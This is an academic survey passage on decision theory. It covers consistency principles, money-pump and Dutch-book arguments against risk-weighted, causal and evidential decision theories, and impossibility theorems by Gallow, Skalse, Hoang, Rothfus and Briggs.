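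### One principle for both disputes

Weatherson argues that a single consistency requirement bears on both disputes. His Single Choice Principle concerns problems in which an agent makes only one choice. Roughly, it is rational for her to plan "if I get there, I will do *X*" exactly when doing *X* is rational once she is there. The principle treats "What should I do if *p* is true?" and "*p* is true, so what should I do?" as the same question.

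Buchak's theory violates this principle. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million at once. An agent who draws one of tickets 1 to 11 learns only that her ticket is among those eleven, and chooses between a sure million and *R*, the lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the utilities above, she plans before the draw to take the million, because D is worth 1 and C only 0.9851. After drawing one of the eleven tickets, she prefers *R*, because it is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, and the million is still worth 1.

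Weatherson argues that the principle forces the risk function *r* to be linear, which reduces Buchak's theory to expected utility theory. If *r* is continuous, a short calculation shows why. Suppose that, on reaching the choice, the agent is indifferent between a sure utility of *r*(*q*) and a gamble that yields utility 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. She reaches the choice with probability *p*, and the principle requires her to be indifferent in advance as well.

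- If she gets 0 when she doesn't reach the choice, then *r*(*p*) × *r*(*q*) = *r*(*pq*). Only powers satisfy this, so *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup> for some positive *k*.
- If she gets 1 when she doesn't reach it, then *r*(*q*) + *r*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*(*q*)) = *r*(1 − *p* + *pq*). When *p* and *q* are both 1/2, this becomes 2 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 = 3<sup>*k*</sup>, and the only positive solution is *k* = 1.

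The principle also causes trouble for EDT. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the game ends at once if the million is missing. Before looking, an evidentialist prefers the plan of taking one box, because it is evidence that the million is there. Once she sees the million, she prefers to take both. A causalist prefers taking both at either time, provided that the predictor has already acted. If the predictor has not, the causalist must treat her plan as the answer to a hypothetical question and ignore its effect on the prediction. With further assumptions, Weatherson arrives at a form of CDT on which a choice is rational only if it still looks best when the agent supposes that she will make it.

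A resolute chooser can reject the principle. When she plans, she evaluates the whole lottery, in which taking the million makes a good outcome certain. After the draw, she evaluates only what remains. She can say these are different questions and carry out her plan, even though she would prefer the gamble if she considered it afresh. Weatherson grants that violating his principle does not expose anyone to a sure loss, so he objects only that she is inconsistent.

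The resolute chooser seems right that the principle is not neutral, because it assumes that outcomes that can no longer happen should not affect the choice. People who reject Independence have already denied something very similar. But she still has to explain why a millionaire's prize on a ticket she did not draw should stop her from taking the gamble.

### How secure the axioms are

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* holds that representation theorems offer the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, because they start from "minimal and intuitively plausible constraints". The axioms have some advantages over verdicts about cases. A reader can understand Transitivity without imagining a nearly perfect predictor. Each axiom also applies to every choice, so a theorist cannot easily tailor it to a few favourite examples.

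Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximising expected utility. The axioms taken together therefore cannot be more certain than the claim that rational preferences can be represented this way. The proof may persuade someone who finds each axiom obvious, but someone who keeps her Allais preferences after careful thought can use it to conclude that Independence is not a requirement of rationality.

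People judge these axioms partly by cases, as they do causal dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Independence compelling in the abstract, but notes that people who violate it in Allais's problem don't seem irrational. A different case supports Continuity. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries some risk of death, even though they think no chance of gaining $10 could justify any such risk. Preferences that matched that belief would violate the axiom.

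Some of the assumptions are hard to see as requirements of rationality. Completeness requires people to be able to compare any two options, even two very different careers. Savage's theorem requires preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that yields a large omelette if the egg is rotten. Surely nobody is irrational for lacking a preference about that act. A defender can make the weaker claim that a rational person's actual preferences must fit into some larger set that obeys the axioms, but that claim needs its own defence.

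The axioms do not all deserve the same confidence. Few people would defend their own circular preferences once they noticed them, but many would defend their Allais preferences, which violate Independence. Those who still think Independence is a requirement often look beyond its intuitive appeal and argue that anyone who violates it can end up accepting a series of trades that leaves her worse off for certain.

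## Sure-loss arguments

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss even though she finds each bet acceptable. For example, a man who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain might buy a bet on each at the same time. In a money pump, the agent receives offers one after another, which usually exploit her preferences instead of her beliefs. Both kinds of argument need the bridge principle that a rational agent never voluntarily accepts a foreseeable loss. Most money pumps need this principle to cover a series of choices, each of which looks sensible to the agent when she makes it.

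### Circular preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in prestige costs her only $500, but she prefers assistant to full because the $1,000 gap in pay is large. She starts as a full professor. The dean charges her $20 to become an assistant professor, $20 more to become an associate professor, and another $20 to become a full professor again, so she ends up where she began with $60 less.

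She could protect herself by thinking ahead and refusing some of the swaps. The dean then needs a different scheme, which he can explain to her in advance. He asks for $20 to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant professorship. At the second offer she would therefore in effect be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So her choice now is between staying a full professor with $20 less and becoming an associate professor, and she pays the $20 to keep the post she already had.

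In decision theory, a sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and plans around them. Her knowledge of the whole scheme matters because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

### The Allais preferences in a decision tree

People with the Allais preferences prefer A (a 10% chance of $5 million) to B (an 11% chance of $1 million), but D (a sure million) to C, which turns that million into $5 million with probability 10% and into nothing with probability 1%. Take an agent who follows Buchak's theory with the numbers used earlier, and who holds D. She has up to two choices to make:

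1. Before the draw, she can pay a fee to lock in her million. The fee would lower its utility from 1 to 0.99.
2. If she doesn't pay and one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, she can keep her million or swap it for *R*, a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other tickets simply pay her the million.

At the second point *R* is worth about 1.24 to her, so she would swap. She knows this at the first point, so not paying there amounts to holding C, which is worth 0.9851. Paying is worth 0.99, so she pays. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up with a million minus the fee, when she could have had the full million by declining both offers. The tree follows one that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) turns Hammond's tree into a money pump.

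Someone can have the Allais preferences without preferring *R* to a sure million. Gustafsson gives another decision tree for such people. A fair coin decides whether the agent chooses between A and B or between C and D, and her preferred option in each pair carries a small fee, which she is willing to pay. Taking A on heads and D on tails gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, in each case minus the fee. Taking B on heads and C on tails would have given her the same chances with no fee. She does not do worse on every ticket, so the argument needs the further principle, which Buchak accepts, that a lottery becomes worse if every prize in it shrinks.

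### Resolute and sophisticated replies

A resolute chooser declines to pay the fee and then keeps her million as planned. Gustafsson objects that by keeping it she freely acts against her own preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree she can still reach. The resolute chooser denies this, for much the same reason she rejected Weatherson's Single Choice Principle.

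A sophisticated chooser pays the fee and defends doing so. Buchak has argued along these lines that the agent cannot secure the free million at the start, because she cannot make her later self keep it. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, since they are the reason she can't rely on herself. He also holds that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so it does not matter that few people will ever meet such a dean.

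His answer is convincing for circular preferences, which few people defended. It is weaker for the Allais preferences, because people often pay to restrain their later selves without seeming irrational. They usually do so because they expect their desires to change, and this agent's desires stay the same. But anyone who accepts Buchak's theory already believes that a gamble's appeal can depend on the larger gamble it is part of, and so will expect the agent's view of *R* to change after the draw.

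### The Adversarial Offer

Two-boxers say that they end up poorer only because the predictor left them less money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) set out to find a case in which a causal decision theorist could keep his money but hands it over anyway.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer cannot randomise. On EDT, buying either box has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he should refuse.

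On CDT, he uses his present probabilities. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> be his probabilities that she predicted box 1, box 2 and neither.

- Box 1 contains money with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>.
- Box 2 contains money with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>.

The probabilities that each box contains $3 add up to 1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. But the seller makes 25 cents on average. Once the buyer has paid, he also expects to lose 25 cents, because he now thinks his box is 75% likely to be empty.

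A causalist could object that the average loss of 25 cents is calculated the evidentialist's way, and that how to calculate it is what the two sides dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, but on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit himself on Monday to refusing the boxes, so he treats Tuesday's choice as an event to predict. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying the 20 cents. He then loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have lost nothing by turning down both offers.

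The fault lies in Tuesday's choice, because an evidentialist who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. The scheme does not depend on the seller having inside information, since someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed.

### Can a causalist avoid the loss?

The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting the buyer. Suppose she guesses which box he will buy with 55% accuracy and puts $2.10 in the other. He values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who knows its code can predict it perfectly.

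If the buyer has a coin whose result the seller cannot predict, he can let it pick the box and make at least 50 cents on average. But a causalist never strictly prefers tossing the coin and is indifferent only when both boxes look equally good, so some causalists will never toss. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Choosing a box at random then has a causal expected value of about −$1, so no causalist will do it, and the original problem returns.

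Some causalists add a requirement of ratifiability: an option must still look best to someone who expects to take it. This rules out buying either box, because a buyer who expects to buy one will think the other looks better. It also rules out refusing, because if he expects to refuse, both boxes are probably full. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, accepts this and concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an evidentialist. If she can, no option is stable. In that case Schwarz thinks it intuitively better to buy nothing, but could understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right.

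Schwarz's version of CDT does not recommend the loss, but it gives the buyer no clear advice when the seller can foresee everything. The buyer still has to choose on Tuesday, and the refusal that Schwarz finds intuitive does not follow from causal expected utility.

The same approach does better against a Dutch book by Ahmed, which Schwarz discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would press it, and pays $1 if he forecast that she would not. Afterwards she can bet on the forecast's accuracy, winning $0.50 if it was right and losing $1.50 if it was wrong. She trusts the predictor, so she will take the bet. If she presses, she loses 50 cents whatever he forecast. Yet if she begins more than 50% confident that he forecast pressing, CDT seems to recommend pressing, because not pressing would probably cost her $1.50. Schwarz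 replies that her beliefs should change as she deliberates. If she settles on not pressing, she becomes confident that he foresaw it and expects to gain 50 cents. Pressing may also be stable once she expects to press, so Schwarz prefers a form of CDT that requires choosing the best stable option.

Defenders of CDT could also argue that such scenarios are irrelevant because they fall outside the conditions a decision theory is meant to handle. This argument is hard to make for people who use Newcomb's problem to support CDT, since the Adversarial Offer closely resembles that problem. A seller who can predict what followers of CDT will choose also has a motive to make such an offer.

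The buyer could instead keep several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its lowest expected payoff across them. He would then buy nothing, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing pays $1,000 more in expectation on every distribution. This repair seems underrated. Refusing the boxes does not violate causal dominance, because a purchase leaves the buyer either $2 up or $1 down. The Adversarial Offer therefore threatens the combination of causal reasoning with a single probability distribution, but not the main argument for two-boxing, though Oesterheld and Conitzer call it "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT".

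### Selves at different times

An agent is dynamically consistent if she later makes the choices in the plan she earlier judged best. Agents who follow CDT or EDT are not always consistent in this way. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist wants to be a one-boxer only until the prediction is made, and when the boxes are transparent, an evidentialist wants to be one only until she looks. Dynamic inconsistency need not cost an agent money. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a two-stage game in which an agent who follows his preferred form of CDT earns $125 if she makes her choices one at a time, but only $75 on average if she must choose a plan for both.

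Oesterheld and Conitzer think these changes of mind are easy to defend because something happens in between. The causalist loses her influence over the box, or the evidentialist sees what is in it. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. They also consider having the buyer do on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday. This policy removes the certain loss, but not the average loss when there is no Monday offer. It may also make a person's choice in Newcomb's problem depend on whether she faced a trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor examined her.

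Brian Hedden's view, time-slice rationality, rejects the demand for consistency over time. As DiGiovanni explains it, a person today and the same person tomorrow are different decision-makers, and the later one need only treat the earlier one as she would any other agent she might need to coordinate with. If their choices together produce a sure loss, neither of them chose the sequence. One objection is that the two have the same values, so the later self should want the million that a disposition to one-box brings. DiGiovanni answers that once the later self can see what is in the boxes, leaving money behind cannot make the million more likely. If the earlier self wanted the later one to one-box, she should have found a way to bind her, and forming an intention isn't enough.

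This is a reasonable defence when the two selves have different evidence, which is DiGiovanni's main reason for separating them. But the buyer learns nothing important between Monday and Tuesday. And if there is no Monday offer, he makes only one choice, so dividing him into time-slices does not help.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow defends causalists in a similar way against a problem he devised. The agent may take one of three boxes, whose contents depend on a prediction of which box she will end up with. Whichever box she ends up with, that box was predicted 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time.

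| Prediction | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

She picks A, say. An assistant then withdraws C and offers to swap A for B for $60. If *a* is her probability of keeping A, her probabilities for the three predictions are 0.1 + 0.7*a*, 0.8 − 0.7*a* and 0.1. So on CDT:

- Keep A: 70*a* − 70
- Pay and take B: 70*a* − 60

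Paying is $10 better whatever *a* is. The same is true if she starts with B and the assistant offers C, or if she starts with C and he offers A. Whichever box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60 a round. She could have picked her final box for free at the start.

Gallow accepts the result and calls it an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. Herders who each act sensibly can ruin a shared pasture, and an agent who can't bind her later selves can be ruined in the same way. Schwarz replies that no such tragedy can arise among people who all care only about the total good, and that both selves care only about the total payoff. He thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem. If the predictor also foresees the agent's first choice, a causalist who starts with A finds a bill for $100 in it, because the predictor knew she would swap. An evidentialist who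 starts with A keeps it and finds it empty.

Schwarz seems right that the selves have no conflict of interest, and his comparison explains why causalists keep picking bad boxes. But the usual defense of two-boxing, that the agent got as much as she could given what was in the boxes, applies here only to the swap. It doesn't apply to the two choices together, because with the same contents the causalist would have been $60 richer if she had started with her final box and kept it.

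### Losses for evidentialists

Evidentialists also have trouble with sequences of choices. In Wells's example, a player pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light. Gallow gives a simpler example, in which an evidentialist chooses between boxes L and M on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. If a 90% reliable predictor forecast L, L holds $100 and M holds $110. If he forecast M, L is empty and M holds $10. On EDT, L is worth $90 and M is worth $20.

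Oliver has looked inside the boxes and would like to tell her what he saw. She knows that if she listens she will take M, which always holds $10 more than L. She expects Oliver to get $20 if she does that, and $90 if she doesn't listen and takes L. So if the only way to keep him quiet is to give up $60 of his money, she gives it up, because the expected $30 that remains is still more than $20. Whatever the boxes hold, Oliver gets $70 less than if she had listened and taken M. She will answer that refusing to listen makes it likely that L holds $100, in the only sense of "makes" that matters to her.

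Conitzer also published a Dutch book against evidentialists in 2015, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes and she can't remember earlier awakenings. Gallow points out that causalists cannot excuse CDT's losses in sequences of choices and still use Wells's case as an objection to EDT. Evidentialists likewise cannot object to CDT's 20-cent loss while excusing EDT's losses in sequences.

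### One choice or a sequence

For a single choice, "foreseeable loss" can mean either a loss the agent expects given that she makes the choice or a loss that occurs in every state she cannot affect. The man with the rain bets loses in both senses. If the seller in the Adversarial Offer were a perfect predictor, the buyer would know that any box he bought would be empty. This would be a foreseeable loss only in the first sense, because the box he left behind would hold $3. The principle therefore counts against CDT here only if "foreseeable loss" has the first meaning, which a causalist has no reason to grant.

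The 20 cents are a loss in both senses, since they are gone whatever the boxes contain. But the buyer loses them only because of how he would choose the next day, so the principle has to cover both choices together. An orthodox causalist therefore needs two defences, one against each version of the case.

Judging each choice separately also weakens a causalist's case for expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for Independence all rely on a conflict between the plan an agent prefers in advance and the choices she prefers when she comes to make them. A causalist who sees nothing wrong with such conflicts can no longer use these arguments against Buchak. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it odd to accept sure-loss arguments for expected utility but reject those that go further. That would be odd for someone whose only reason for maximising expected utility was the threat of a money pump, but a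 causalist who accepts Independence because it seems obviously true loses much less by giving up money-pump arguments.

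## Impossibility theorems

An impossibility theorem proves that certain conditions, each attractive on its own, cannot all hold together. Followers of CDT and followers of EDT both needlessly lose money in some sequences of choices, and an impossibility theorem can show that no theory avoids every such fault.

Suppose a theorem shows that conditions *A*, *B* and *C* are jointly inconsistent. Anyone who accepts two of them must reject the third, but the proof gives no reason to reject one rather than another. Choosing requires a bridge principle, such as "rationality requires *A* and *B*", which opponents will usually dispute.

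### Stability or the sure-thing principle

Gallow's theorem in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* is a clear example. A decision theory is stable, in his sense, if its ranking of the options depends only on each option's value in each state and the probability of each state given each option, and not on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose an option. CDT is unstable, as Death in Damascus shows. Gallow thinks a permission that lapses as soon as somebody uses it is not a real permission.

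He shows that no stable theory can meet three further conditions:

- The sure-thing principle holds for events that do not causally depend on the choice.
- An option is irrational if the best it could bring is worse than the worst that any other option could bring.
- For an agent who is neutral about risk, an expected amount counts the same as a sure one.

The proof uses only two small games. In both, a perfect predictor has foreseen whether the agent will choose option A or B.

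The first game has a 20% chance of a bonus round, in which A pays $1 and B pays nothing. Otherwise, the predictor has put $1 behind whichever option the player will not choose. A is better in the bonus round. Outside it, the options are symmetrical, so neither is better. By the sure-thing principle, A is better overall.

In the second game, the predictor has again put $1 behind the option she will not choose, except that if he foresaw A, there is a 40% chance that he put 50 cents behind each option instead. The options are equally good if he split the money and symmetrical if he did not, so by the sure-thing principle, neither is better overall.

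The expected payoffs, however, are the same in both games:

| | If she chooses A | If she chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $0.20 | $1 |
| Value of B | $0.80 | $0 |

A stable theory must therefore give a risk-neutral agent the same advice in both games, which contradicts the two verdicts. Orthodox causalists can avoid the contradiction by giving up stability. Evidentialists can avoid it by giving up the sure-thing principle, since EDT favours A in both games. Gallow assumes the other two conditions and concludes that everyone must give up either stability or the sure-thing principle.

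### A losing case for any theory

Yudkowsky and Soares said they knew of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build what looks like such a problem for any decision theory.

An agent may take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. Before filling the boxes, someone worked out what the theory, X, recommends in this exact situation. The opaque box holds $2,000 if X does not permit taking it, and is empty if X does. The agent knows all this.

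| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | Follower of a rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In each row, some rival theory recommends the better box. Randomising does not help X. If X permits an agent to take the opaque box with probability *p*, that box is empty and she averages $1,000(1 − *p*), while an agent following a rival theory that recommends the transparent box gets $1,000 every time.

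If X permits either box, a follower may happen to take the transparent one, and then nobody does better than she does, but following X does not ensure that choice. One could amend X to require the transparent box in this problem, but the same construction could then be applied to the amended theory. (Skalse's discussion of this case appears to swap the two boxes, but this does not affect the argument.) Letting X's advice vary with an agent's initial beliefs does not help either, because whoever fills the boxes can take those beliefs into account.

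Two-boxers cannot excuse a loss here as they do in Newcomb's problem, because everybody finds the same boxes. There is also no need to predict the agent. Computing what X recommends is enough, and that must be possible if people can follow X.

The proof depends more than it seems to on the assumption that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. An agent who knows what X permits also knows what is in the opaque box. Suppose X tells agents who know what is in both boxes to take the one with more money. If X permits the opaque box, that box is empty, so X should forbid it. If X forbids it, the box holds $2,000, so X should require it. X therefore has no consistent recommendation. CDT and EDT both seem to be in this position when the agent can work everything out, so they give no answer in this case rather than a wrong one. This does little to vindicate them, since followers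 of a rival theory can still get the $2,000.

FDT appears to avoid the contradiction. It recommends the transparent box, because its followers get $1,000 if its output is "transparent" and nothing if its output is "opaque". But this means they take $1,000 while knowing that the other box holds twice as much.

### Three replies and Newcomb's problem

Skalse considers the reply that the problem is unfair, but a principle that would exclude the problem is hard to find. The agent can win, since the better box is available to her, and the payoff depends only on which box she takes. Whoever filled the boxes need not know which theory she follows. The problem looks fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's rough definition, although it resembles their unfair game with the copied agent.

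One might exclude it because its description involves self-reference. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares rational choice with the logic of truth, where sentences like "this sentence is false" cause trouble, and proposes a principle of acyclicity to block such paradoxical reasoning. Gaifman argues for the principle on grounds of coherence and discusses Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma in light of it. Anyone who uses such a principle against Skalse's boxes has to check whether it also excludes versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works out what the agent's own theory recommends, since one-boxers would then lose some of the evidence they favour.

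Another reply is that followers of X and followers of its rival do not face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two situations can be the same: they have the same options and consequences, they look the same to the agents, or the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Followers of X and followers of its rival face the same situation in the first two senses but perhaps not in the third. An agent who knows that she follows X will regard her taking the opaque box as evidence that X permits this, and so as evidence that the box is empty, but a follower of the rival will not.

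This reply has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. A causalist and an evidentialist who know which theories they follow can each predict their own choice and infer what the opaque box contains. Their probabilities therefore also differ, so comparing their winnings would no longer count. The comparison still counts only for agents who cannot predict what they will do, and Skalse says some people may find this restriction undesirable.

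A defender of X can also accept that the rival's followers get more but maintain that X is right. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it recommended the opaque box, they would get nothing, so X gives the best advice it could. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward, because the rival's followers, who take $2,000, do not seem to have made a mistake. What is rational would then depend on which theory one follows, and he suspects that this reply is equivalent to saying that the agents face different problems.

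In Newcomb's problem, the reply can support either side. If a theory can be right even though its followers end up poorer than others, then CDT is not refuted by the fact that two-boxers end up poorer. But the defense of X was that its followers would have done worse if it had recommended something else. If the predictor tracks which theory people follow, the same reasoning favors recommending one-boxing. It seems simplest to drop the requirement that the right theory never be outperformed, which was the target of Skalse's proof.

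### A prize the agent does not expect to take

Skalse's construction uses what a theory recommends. Hoang's *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) gets a similar result from what an agent believes about herself. Hoang calls a decision counterfactually bad if, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative has a higher expected reward conditional on her choosing it. EDT uses the same standard. He assumes that she gives every option a positive probability, since otherwise the conditional expectation is undefined.

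The agent must choose one of *n* opaque boxes. A predictor knows her data and her initial beliefs, so he can compute how likely she thinks she is to choose each box. He goes through the boxes in order, puts a prize in the first one whose probability is 1/*n* or less, and leaves the rest empty. Such a box must exist, because *n* probabilities all above 1/*n* would add up to more than 1. The agent knows the procedure and her own probabilities, so she knows which box holds the prize. Every other choice is counterfactually bad. But she assigns a probability of at most 1/*n* to choosing the prize box, so she assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to making a bad choice.

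For example, with four boxes and probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the prize is in the third box, and she is 80% confident that she will not choose that box. With a hundred boxes, she is at least 99% confident of choosing badly. If she is only nearly certain that the predictor knows her beliefs, the bound falls only slightly.

Nothing stops the agent from taking the third box. The theorem limits only how likely she thinks she is to take it, so an agent who is badly mistaken about herself could win every time. But no agent can always take the best box and be sure that she does, because she would then assign a probability of 1 to taking the prize box, which the theorem rules out. Hoang highlights this by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. He argues that a decision procedure may often pick the option with the highest conditional expectation,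 but that no procedure can guarantee it.

The result does not favour CDT over EDT, because the agent knows where the prize is and both theories advise her to take it. The result depends on an environment that responds to her uncertainty about her own choice. Hoang points out that the theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, because in Hutter's framework the reward for an act cannot depend on how likely the agent thought the act was.

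### Consistency over time

Ahmed has argued that causalists are dynamically inconsistent. In a 2018 talk, *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus used an example by Brian Skyrms to argue that evidentialists fare little better. His 2024 paper of the same title generalises the point. The charges against causalists and evidentialists depend on certain assumptions about what the agent believes. Rothfus shows that, under those assumptions, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent in a similar way. Dynamic inconsistency is then no reason to prefer one such theory to another.

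One can respond by giving up a postulate, by tolerating the inconsistency, or by denying that a rational agent would ever have the beliefs in question. Rothfus's dissertation, *The Logic of Planning*, develops the third response for causalists. He defends Autonomy, the principle that a rational agent treats her acts as evidence only for what she believes they cause. He proves that causalists who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent, and he gives a method for constructing inconsistencies from violations of it.

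An agent in Newcomb's problem violates Autonomy, because taking one box is evidence that the box contains $1 million but does not cause the money to be there. If rationality requires Autonomy, a fully rational agent would never be in that position, and CDT and EDT would always give her the same advice, which would end the dispute between them. But an agent who has watched a predictor succeed a thousand times has excellent evidence that choices and predictions are correlated, and it is hard to see why she should ignore that evidence just because it makes her plans unstable.

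The strength of such a theorem depends on how much consistency it requires. Rothfus requires dynamic consistency in general, which an evidentialist violates if she plans to one-box but changes her mind on seeing the million. Schwarz considers a more limited principle, on which a plan that an agent may rationally choose should also be rational to carry out if the agent learns nothing relevant between choices. The evidentialist does not violate this principle, because she learns something relevant when she sees the million.

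*Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper listed on Rothfus's page at PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, contains another impossibility result. It concerns two principles:

- In assessing what to do, an agent should never use the value of events that her evidence rules out.
- If she knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, she should already do the same.

No theory, including a compromise between CDT and EDT, can satisfy both principles if it agrees with CDT and EDT whenever those two agree. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist takes only one box, even though she knows she would take both if she could see inside the opaque one, whatever she saw. This violates the second principle. A causalist satisfies that principle because she takes both boxes, as she would if she could see inside. But if the predictor is infallible, her calculation includes the $1,001,000 she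 would get by taking both boxes with the million present, which she is certain will not happen. On a natural reading, that violates the first principle.

### Future selves as voters

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) offers an explanation of why people keep finding counterexamples to every decision theory. An agent's beliefs after choosing may depend on what she chose. Briggs therefore treats her possible future selves as voters and a decision rule as a way of combining their votes.

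In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the two possible selves rate the options as follows:

| | Self who took one box | Self who took both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Both selves rate two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. EDT nevertheless recommends one-boxing, because it compares only each self's rating of her own act, which is $990,000 for the one-boxer and $11,000 for the two-boxer. CDT averages the selves' ratings of each act, weighting each self by the agent's present probability of becoming her, so two-boxing comes out ahead whatever those probabilities are. When there are only two options, Wedgwood's theory, which Briggs calls benchmark theory, compares the margins by which each self prefers her own act to the other. The margin is −$1,000 for the one-boxer and $1,000 for the two-boxer, so this theory also recommends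 two-boxing.

In the Psychopath Button the voters disagree. Suppose Paul would be 95% confident that he was a psychopath if he pressed, and 5% confident if he refrained. With Wedgwood's utilities, the ratings are:

| | Self who pressed | Self who refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −85 | 5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Each self wishes he had chosen differently, but the one who pressed wishes it far more strongly. EDT and benchmark theory both recommend refraining. CDT weights the selves by Paul's initial confidence in each act, so it recommends pressing if he begins less than about 5.6% confident that he will press. Briggs holds that benchmark theory goes wrong in other cases, where CDT and EDT seem right.

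With three options, the voters' majority preferences can form a cycle. In the game from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, a self who took box A ranks the boxes B, A, C, one who took B ranks them C, B, A, and one who took C ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B. This is Condorcet's paradox of majority voting. Voting theorists can avoid some paradoxes by counting how strongly people prefer one candidate to another, but EDT, CDT and benchmark theory already use the strength of preferences, and each has counterexamples.

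Briggs concludes that no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can. But Briggs thinks that the tickle defence applies to most decisions. In those cases, an agent learns nothing new from her act about matters she cannot affect, so all her future selves give each option the same rating and the three theories agree.

An evidentialist may ask why future selves should have a vote. The one-boxer's future self thinks she should have taken both boxes, but she is very probably a millionaire. Someone who does not mind that regret has no reason to count the future selves' unanimous vote against one-boxing. The voting framework explains how the theories differ, but it is less persuasive as a source of conditions that every theory must meet.

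### Deciding what to give up

People who accept the same incompatibility often draw opposite conclusions from it. Some recent theories evaluate options by their degree of ratifiability, roughly how well an option holds up assuming one chooses it. According to abstracts on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, Jack Spencer rejects such theories because they conflict with the platitude that it is always permissible to choose what one knows to be one's best option. Gallow agrees that they conflict, but thinks defenders of one such theory should reject the platitude. He also denies that Spencer and orthodox causal decision theorists are in a position to accept it.

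A theorist can also accept a fault that a theorem exposes. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart argues, against many philosophers, that we need not reject a theory just because it is self-defeating, meaning that it leads its followers to avoidable outcomes that are bad by the theory's own aims. If he is right, a proof that every attractive theory is sometimes self-defeating does not rule them all out.

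Such proofs are more decisive against blanket demands. If Skalse's problem is fair, nobody can require a theory that is never outperformed in a fair problem, and a critic who faults CDT merely for losing somewhere has an objection to every theory. (Programs that compete with one another are in the same position, as no program is best against all opponents.)

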